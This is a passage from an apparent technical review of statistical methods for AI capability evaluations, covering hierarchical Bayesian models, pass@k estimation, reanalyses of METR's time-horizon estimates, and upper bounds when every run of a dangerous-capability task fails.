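This partial pooling is sensible for a task with two runs, since two failures are weak evidence, but it can also hide a dangerous exception. If the typical task in a domain succeeds 10% of the time and σ_task is 1, a task that succeeded in both of its two runs gets an estimate of only 31%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on σ_task, which evaluators estimate from the spread between tasks. With few tasks or domains, the prior largely determines σ_task. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents it as an advantage of hierarchical models that they dampen noise from tasks with few questions, but concedes that prior information about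 performance is hard to obtain and express.

### What HiBayES checks

AISI has its own framework for fitting such models, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates on real evaluation results. The software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that produces a long sequence of parameter values whose frequencies approximate the posterior distribution.

Most of the checks concern this algorithm. Users run four chains, or sequences of draws, and confirm that the chains agree, that they contain enough effectively independent draws, and that the software reports few or no numerical failures. In the first worked example, the plotted chains mixed well. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend simulating from the priors before fitting. They mention posterior predictive checks as another option, but one "not covered here". Convergence is necessary, but it shows only that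 the software has computed the posterior properly. The single-rate model that failed on the ten-task example would pass all of these convergence tests.

The first example compares one system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The ordinary 95% formula gives 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so with this many questions the hierarchical model hardly changes the uncertainty within each domain. Luettgau and colleagues argue that conventional standard errors are misleadingly narrow by comparison, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. The hierarchical model does change the overall average, which lies midway between the two domains. A simple average of all the answers is about 78% because most of the questions test reasoning.

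The priors need more scrutiny than they get in the example. Luettgau and colleagues call them mildly informative, but the prior for σ_domain is concentrated below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the two domains each lie roughly 0.9 from their midpoint. The example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed this prior, but a dangerous-capability evaluation may have only ten runs. With σ_domain fixed at 0.1 and an average success rate of 50%, ten successes in ten runs would raise a domain's estimate only to about 51%.

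In the second example, GPT-4o did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, and conventional tests gave the same result. The framework's rule for comparing systems is more doubtful. It counts two systems as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A system with very few runs has such a wide interval that it could count as equivalent to much weaker or much stronger systems.

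The third example is closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It covers 11,650 runs by four systems on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. The runs used different settings for reasoning effort, which is how much a system reasons before it answers. On most tasks, the systems either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues fitted three hierarchical models: a beta-binomial with an effect of reasoning effort, a binomial with the same effect, and a binomial without it. They compared the three by WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data from its fit to the existing data minus a penalty for flexibility. In the beta-binomial, which did best, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

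This supports using the beta-binomial for agent evaluations, but WAIC only ranks the candidates, so the best of the three may still fit badly. The beta-binomial also differs from the model without reasoning effort in two ways, so its better WAIC does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A beta-binomial without that effect would have been a cleaner comparison. None of the three examples measures bias or coverage, because the true success rates are unknown.

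### Methods that ignore the hierarchy

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods: the ordinary confidence interval, the item-level bootstrap and the cluster bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. The item-level version resamples individual items and ignores their grouping, while the cluster version resamples whole groups.

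The study used two question-answer cases and one agent benchmark, and varied the amount of data given to each method on the agent benchmark. The methods that ignored hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could make systems look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

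The cluster bootstrap has difficulty with few groups partly because it can draw the same group repeatedly. With two domains, half of the resampled data sets contain the same domain twice. For the coding and reasoning results above, overall performance would be near 47% in a quarter of the resampled data sets and near 84% in another quarter. Resampling single runs instead does not solve this, because it leaves out the variation between tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling single runs makes intervals far too narrow for agents that operate computers, and proposes resampling at each level in turn, first tasks, then test conditions, then runs.

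Stable estimates are valuable when runs are expensive, but they can still be inaccurate. A strong prior, for example, makes estimates stable by keeping them near the prior regardless of the data. The fourfold result therefore favours the hierarchical model only if its estimate is also close to the truth.

### Success within many attempts

A risk assessment for a persistent attacker needs the probability of success within k attempts, because the attacker may try hundreds of times. This probability is awkward to estimate when evaluators can run each task only a few times, as is often the case. For ranking systems, however, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend in *Don't Pass@k* that developers stop using this measure, because rankings by average success stabilize after fewer runs. They confirmed this in simulations with known success rates.

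Bowyer and colleagues suggested a hierarchical Bayesian model for this but could not see how to build a conventional interval. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe an earlier approach that sorts the tasks' observed success rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to them. That approach ignores the uncertainty in rates estimated from a few runs. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fit a mixture of one to four Beta distributions to the counts of successes and failures, and derive conventional intervals from the fit. With one Beta distribution, the probability that all k attempts at a new task fail is the beta-binomial probability of no successes in k runs.

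They tested the method on 104 combinations of system and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs of each task. They fitted it to a small random subset of the runs and compared its predictions with the results from all 80. This test lies between simulation and ordinary checking, because the runs are real but the 80-run results serve as an approximate truth. From five runs per task, they predicted two measures of performance over 60 attempts. One was the probability of 60 successes in a row, and the other was the probability of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. Inserting raw success rates into the formulas gave errors of 13 to 15 percentage points, averaged over the two measures. The Beta fits reduced this average error to about 5 and 7 points on two collections of mathematics problems, and to 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level questions.

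The Beta fit loses its advantage when the number of runs reaches k, the number of attempts of interest. Tironi and colleagues found that a direct count was then more accurate in every comparison. The count uses every way of choosing k of the recorded runs and requires no assumption about how tasks differ.

For 20 systems tested on a set of 30 mathematics problems, all 60 of the 95% intervals contained the 80-run result. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average because they allow for a different choice of problems. The 80-run results came from the same 30 problems, which made them easier to cover, so the test does not establish 95% coverage for new problems.

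The greatest risk in extrapolation comes from tasks that a system never solves. Under a single Beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α), so the long-run forecast depends on α. But α depends on how many tasks have success rates just above zero, which can't be determined from a handful of runs. In the ten-task example, the beta-binomial fit predicts that the share of new tasks with at least one success rises from about half after 10 attempts to 58% after 100 and 65% after 1,000. The same data are also consistent with half of all such tasks being impossible for the system, in which case the share would never exceed 50%.

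A zero-inflated model gives some tasks a success rate of exactly zero. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared hierarchical priors on three programming benchmarks and found zero inflation particularly informative where many tasks had success rates near zero. Dangerous-capability evaluations often have many such tasks. However, a zero-inflated model can classify a task as impossible when the system would have solved it on the thousandth attempt.

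### Whether simulated runs resemble real ones

Simulated data usually make the method under test look better than it is. If an analyst draws task difficulties from a bell curve and fits a statistical model that assumes a bell curve, good coverage shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real tasks follow a bell curve. A more demanding simulation deliberately violates an assumption, as Bayarri and Castellanos did when they drew group means from a skewed distribution.

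Independence between runs is the most useful assumption to violate when simulating evaluation data. Suppose ten runs of a task share an outside influence, such as a network fault, and have a correlation of 0.2 beyond what the task's own success rate explains. They carry about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent runs. A simulation that generates independent runs would not reveal this loss of information.

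Published repeated runs can be used to test this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three AI systems on 500 software-repair tasks, using two kinds of agent software and two randomness settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts at tasks in all. The gap between a combination's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

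Their figures are detailed enough to compare with the output of simple statistical models. In the table, the single-rate model is fitted only to the average success rate. The beta-binomial is also fitted to the share of tasks with at least one success in five runs, so its other two figures are predictions. The spread is the standard deviation of the score across complete passes through the benchmark.

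| System and result | Real runs | Single rate | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview: at least one success in five | 52.9% | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview: five successes in five | 15.5% | 0.5% | 17.7% |
| DeepSWE-preview: spread between passes | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Devstral-2: at least one success in five | 76.2% | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| Devstral-2: five successes in five | 49.1% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
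| Devstral-2: spread between passes | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

The beta-binomial fits well for a model with two parameters, although it slightly overstates how often DeepSWE-preview succeeds five times in a row. The spread of scores across passes directly tests whether runs are independent given each task's success rate θ. If they are, the square of the spread should equal the average of θ × (1 − θ) divided by 500. An influence shared by all the tasks in a pass would make the spread larger. The observed spreads are close to the predictions, and with ten passes each one is uncertain by about a quarter, so these two cases give no sign of a large shared influence.

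Independence is plausible here because of how runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the system produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) in both runs, then worded its next step differently. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

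Independent runs fit the results less well for Qwen3-32B with randomness set to zero and the more elaborate agent software, which had a spread of 1.8 points. Independent runs would give about 1.9 if every task had the same success rate, and less if the rates differ, as they clearly do for the other systems. Something may have varied between passes, but one unusual value among twelve is weak evidence. Runs that last for days, like those on AISI's simulated network, have more time to run into shared faults, and Bjarnason and colleagues expect small early differences to matter more as tasks get longer. Simulations for such evaluations should therefore include correlated runs as well as independent ones.

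## Reanalyses of published success rates

METR, a research non-profit, measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. It summarises each system's results in one number, the time horizon, and publishes its run data and analysis code. In 2026, METR staff and several outsiders refitted models to those data, making the time horizon the best-documented case of checking the statistical model behind a published capability estimate.

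METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

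The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. If it has no usable human times, it uses an estimate. The reanalyses use the 228-task suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of the 31.

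### The logistic curve and its two parameters

Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula. If a system has horizon h and slope β, its probability of success at a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

At t = h, the success probability p is 50% for any slope β. The slope determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p = 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

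METR fits h and β separately for each system by finding the values that make the results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so tasks from large families count for less. It computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs.

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The fitted curve then gives it a 98% chance of success at a one-minute task, 91% at a 15-minute task and 37% at a 30-hour task. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is no data to check the curve below about 37%.

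The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't move independently. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, points out that a system can end up with a lower 80% horizon after improving at tasks it solves only 20% of the time, because the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but thinks the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

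### Failures on very short tasks

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a penalty on β². Such penalties are a form of regularization, a common way to keep fitted numbers from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system succeeds at most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the edge of the data, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% on the same runs.

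After this correction, a real misfit remained. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success at trivial tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. These failures strongly influence the fit. If the curve gives a run a 99.9% chance of success, a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at a task with even odds. Fitting can reduce this loss only by flattening the curve.

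Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that every run at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a strictly better record than it had achieved, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other systems' 50% horizons fell much less, probably because they were further from the upper end of the suite's range of task lengths.

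The distortion is worse at lower success rates, which matter when an attacker can retry and needs only one success in ten attempts. METR publishes no 10% horizon, but its formula implies about 480 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the edited data imply roughly 100 hours. The whole difference comes from tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, and both estimates are far longer than the longest task in the suite.

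Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. Some kept the logistic curve but capped predicted success at 99.5%, or gave all systems the same slope. Others used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, or minimised squared errors, which gives surprising failures less influence. A few smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

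To compare the statistical models, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each model to a system's results on the other families, and predicted the system's success on the missing one. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest squared error and the best log score. Apparently, estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. The shared slope puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8.4 hours, 30% below METR's figure. However, several other curves predicted nearly as well, including METR's own. The test also covers only families whose tasks are about as long as those used for fitting, so it can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than any in the suite.

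### The influence of a few long tasks

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, and an analyst might reasonably exclude them in case AI systems have trained on them. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most systems, but cuts it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that are mostly optimisation problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. Barry suspects the result only shows how much a few tasks can influence an estimate.

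METR's intervals already allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks by resampling them, which is why the intervals are so wide. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times under the previous suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 31. The change of suite also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

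The intervals do not allow for errors in the task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors also bias the results, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, so a system that solves them gets too much credit.

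Capping every task length at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Barry also used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds further random errors to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes as the errors grow, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6. The second column is calculated from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

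| Statistical model | 50% horizon as fitted | Adjusted for length errors | Adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

After the adjustment, the four curves nearly agree, so part of their apparent disagreement came from errors in the lengths. The adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data probably already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. Barry can't rule out any true correction from 0% to 60%.

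Another correction to the human times has the opposite effect. METR discards failed human attempts, but a professional giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa defends excluding them, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

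### Runs that agree too often

The checks so far concern the average success rate at each task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also examined how results vary around that average. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families. As in the ten-task example, the discrepancy appeared in the share of unanimous run sets. A run set is the runs of one system at one task, and it is unanimous if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the fitted probabilities were correct and all runs were independent, about 60% of run sets would be unanimous, but 83% were.

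This understates the misfit near the horizon, where it matters most, because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given system that its runs would agree under almost any statistical model. Near the horizon, where the predicted success rate is about one half, only about 3% of sets of six independent runs should be unanimous. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time at another third.

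A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of tasks that a system can do more than its chance of success on any one of them. Treating GPT-5's runs as independent would predict at least one success in six attempts on 98% of these tasks, but the actual share was about two thirds. Because of this misfit, the fitted curve cannot be used to calculate what an attacker could achieve by retrying. The misfit does not invalidate the horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian note, because the horizon depends only on the average success rate at each task length. It also does not make METR's intervals too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples whole tasks and families.

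Nguyen and Fithian's repair, which they call Model 2, combines an item response model with a beta-binomial. It has three parts:

logit(q_ij) = α_j − β × θ_i

θ_i = f(log₂ T_i) + family effect + task effect

p_ij ~ Beta(q_ij × φ, (1 − q_ij) × φ), where φ = (1 − ρ) / ρ

In the first line, α_j is the ability of system j, θ_i is the difficulty of task i, and q_ij is the success rate predicted from them. The slope β is now the same for all systems. The second line lets difficulty depend on human time T_i through a curve f, with random departures from the curve for each family and each task. The third line draws the actual success rate p_ij from a Beta distribution centred on q_ij, because a system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task given its overall ability.

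The parameter ρ is the correlation between runs of the same system at the same task, after accounting for task difficulty. Because correlated runs carry less information than independent ones, a higher ρ gives repeated runs less influence on the fit. One of Barry's alternatives also used a beta-binomial, but it fixed this correlation at 0.1 and had no separate difficulty for each task.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

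Model 2 also relaxes METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It fits the curve f as a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

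To test whether the flat stretch improves predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They evaluated the predictions with four proper scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores evaluate the horizons directly by counting failures at tasks shorter than the horizon and successes at longer ones. For the 80% horizon, a failure at a shorter task counts four times as much as a success at a longer one.

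Model 2 did better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures. So did Model 1, a simpler version that adds only the spline. The shared-slope logistic had itself done better than METR's original fit on eleven of them. Barry also tried splines, without success, but fitted a separate one to each system. A single spline fitted to all 26 systems uses far more data.

Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of its current level. For most individual systems, the difference in scores was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

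None of the twelve scores tests the beta-binomial part, because each depends only on the average success curve. A fit could score well on all twelve and still predict that 60% of run sets are unanimous. Simulating run sets from Model 2 and counting the unanimous ones would test the beta-binomial part directly.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the ability parameters α from Model 2, after rescaling, match METR's published horizon estimates almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do. METR's series therefore seems to be a good measure of general ability on this suite, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

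### Two meanings of 80% success

Tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated this variation with a Bayesian item response model and found that one standard deviation of difficulty corresponds to a factor of about 4.7 in human time. A ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than usual is thus about as hard for AI systems as a typical 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, it is as hard as a typical task of well over three hours.

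Because of this spread, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time across all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. Suppose one standard deviation of difficulty changes the log-odds of success by 1.5, and the system succeeds in 80% of runs at an average task. It then succeeds in 95% of runs at a task one standard deviation easier, but only 47% at a task one standard deviation harder. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel and the two horizons are equal.

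Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon and had overstated what systems can do reliably by about a factor of ten.

METR's staff disagreed in the comments below the post. One researcher said that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to the runs on all tasks of a given length and never calculates an average difficulty. Hard tasks lower the observed success rates and flatten the curve. For a more recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, this researcher compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes with Moss's typical horizon of around 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description of METR's figure but doubted that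 "marginal" was right either.

A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built another Bayesian version, which also used the marginal definition. On an earlier version of the data, it gave 80% horizons for recent leading systems about twice as high as METR's, whereas Moss's were several times lower. The statistician thought the difference probably came from how the two versions treated tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Moss used all tasks, so errors in the estimated lengths counted as differences in difficulty. The statistician's version separated these tasks from those with measured human times and defined the horizon only for the measured ones.

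If an AI system fails a task with a recorded length of 20 minutes, the task may be unusually hard for AI, or it may really take a person two hours. The recorded results can't fully distinguish these explanations, because both produce the same scatter of successes and failures. Two statistical models could therefore pass the same posterior predictive check and still give different 80% horizons. Repeated human timings would help to separate the explanations. Moss did not have the individual timings and expected that modelling the uncertainty in human times would narrow the gap between the two horizons.

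Horizons at higher reliability levels are even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfairly scored. If faults made 2% of tasks impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Four growth curves with the same fit

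Horizons are also used to forecast when AI systems will reach a given capability. Moss modelled each system's ability as a function of its release date, using four growth curves. In the linear version, the horizon doubles at a constant rate. Growth can accelerate in the quadratic version, accelerate or slow down in the power law, and levels off in the saturating version. The four models' leave-one-out log scores differed by at most about 6 points, and their mean squared errors were practically identical.

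| Growth of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Each interval assumes that its curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The scores offer little help in choosing a curve because they measure how well each one predicts missing results for existing systems, and the four curves agree about those. A more relevant test would fit each curve to systems released before some date and predict the results of later ones. With only a few years of data, however, this could test forecasts only a short way ahead.

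A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more strongly curved alternatives would probably fit the early systems badly. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer series. The scores differed by even less, at most about 3 points, although the older systems introduced a kink that no smooth curve followed well. On its website, METR defends its exponential trend by comparing it with a straight line and a hyperbola, which both fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much worse. This comparison rules out some very different shapes but not a modest acceleration. Kwa notes that in one prominent forecast, varying the assumed acceleration moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

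### Which estimates survive

The doubling time changes least under reanalysis. Moss's linear version gives 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's own figure of 131 days for systems since 2023. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. It is stable because it depends only on the slope of a line through the logarithms of the horizons, and an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts that line without changing its slope.

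An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human completion times. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which can't be checked with the public data. Changing the tasks has already had a larger effect than changing the statistical model. With the revised suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

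The 50% horizon of a leading system is much less robust. If a safety framework required extra safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed the threshold under METR's fit but fall short of it under all four curves in Barry's table once they are adjusted for length errors. With a one-hour threshold, the result would be the same under every analysis in that table. Barry found that estimates from reasonable modelling choices generally fall within METR's published intervals, so a developer who used the whole interval rather than the central estimate would be somewhat less affected by the choice of curve.

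Developers have less reason to rely on an 80% horizon, because of two Bayesian analyses that used the same definition, one estimated it above METR's figure and the other below. Calculations of success over repeated attempts are also unreliable unless the statistical model accounts for the agreement between runs. Projected dates several years ahead depend more on the assumed growth curve than on the data.

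The suite is also running out of difficult tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones that require judgement.

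Longer tasks add data to a part of the curve that previously had none, but their human times are harder to establish. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty might not continue beyond a day. If it flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability would look like a huge jump in the time horizon.

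## When every run fails: step-by-step estimates and complete runs

On the most dangerous tasks, evaluators often record no successes. This is the hardest kind of data for a model check, because it contains no pattern to compare with the replicated data. Almost any statistical model that allows low success rates can reproduce such a record.

The table shows this for task D from the earlier five-task example. All ten runs of that task failed. The four statistical models differ only in their prior assumptions about the success rate θ. The last column gives the value that θ exceeds with a posterior probability of at most 2.5%.

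| Assumption before the runs | Replicated records with ten failures | Mean estimate of θ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every θ is equally plausible | 52% | 8% | 28% |
| Beta distribution, both parameters one half | 71% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Even odds that the task is impossible, otherwise every θ equally plausible | 96% | 0.7% | 10% |
| The task is certainly impossible | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All four pass the check. Assuming that the task is impossible gives the closest match, but whether it is impossible is what the evaluators were trying to find out. The tail probability for the number of successes equals 1 under any statistical model, because every replicated record has at least zero successes, so it doesn't help either. A held-out check has a similar weakness, because if the next ten runs also fail, the statistical model that treats the task as impossible scores best.

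The record also doesn't show where the runs went wrong. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, describes a test of whether an agent can reuse something it obtained earlier. Checkpoints within the runs showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly failed to reach the state it was meant to reuse. Its final scores made it seem poor at reuse, but they were weak evidence about that ability.

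### Bounds from zero successes

Without successes, the upper bound on θ depends on the number of runs and on the assumptions that connect them. If the runs are independent and share one success rate, all n of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to a small probability α gives an upper confidence bound:

θ_upper = 1 − α^(1/n)

When every run fails, the upper bound on θ is the highest value at which a record without successes still has a probability of at least α. For ten failures and α = 0.025, the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 31%. The table gives 28% because it uses a uniform prior, which has the same effect on the bound as one extra failure. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the bound is close to 3/n when the number of runs, n, is large. This is called the rule of three.

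Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests that count harmful responses. Ruling out a 1% rate of harm at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a harmful response. If none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, produces a harmful response, the upper bound on the rate is 0.57% at the same confidence.

Kaur also calculates how much such a result should change someone's beliefs, by comparing a given rate of harm with half that rate. After 520 clean trials, the odds of a 1% rate rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would reduce the odds by less than half. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic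 ones.

Long agent tasks make this problem worse. To show at 97.5% confidence that a system succeeds less than once in 2,700 runs, evaluators would need about 10,000 complete runs, all of them failures. The median run time for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy is 42.6 hours, and at that length the runs would take 48 years one after another.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a much cheaper approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method splits a task into ordered steps and starts the AI system at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the step probabilities:

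P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 done) × … × P(step k | steps 1 to k − 1 done)

Phuong and colleagues applied step-by-step estimation to self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four steps. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted runs at every step (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026). Using a uniform prior for each step, Phuong and colleagues put the 97.5% upper bound on the probability of success in one complete run below 1 in 2,700.

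Nearly all of this reduction comes from multiplying the steps' success rates. Each rate has a posterior mean of 1/12, so the product of the four rates has a mean of 1 in 20,736. If the same forty failures had come from complete runs, the upper bound would have been about 9%.

A posterior predictive check shows no serious misfit. Replicated sets of forty step runs contain 3.3 successes on average, but 7.5% contain none. If anything, the uniform priors favored high success rates too much. The check does not test whether the product describes the whole task. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the method also assumes that the AI system must complete every step in the given order and that the prepared starting points resemble the states the system would reach by itself.

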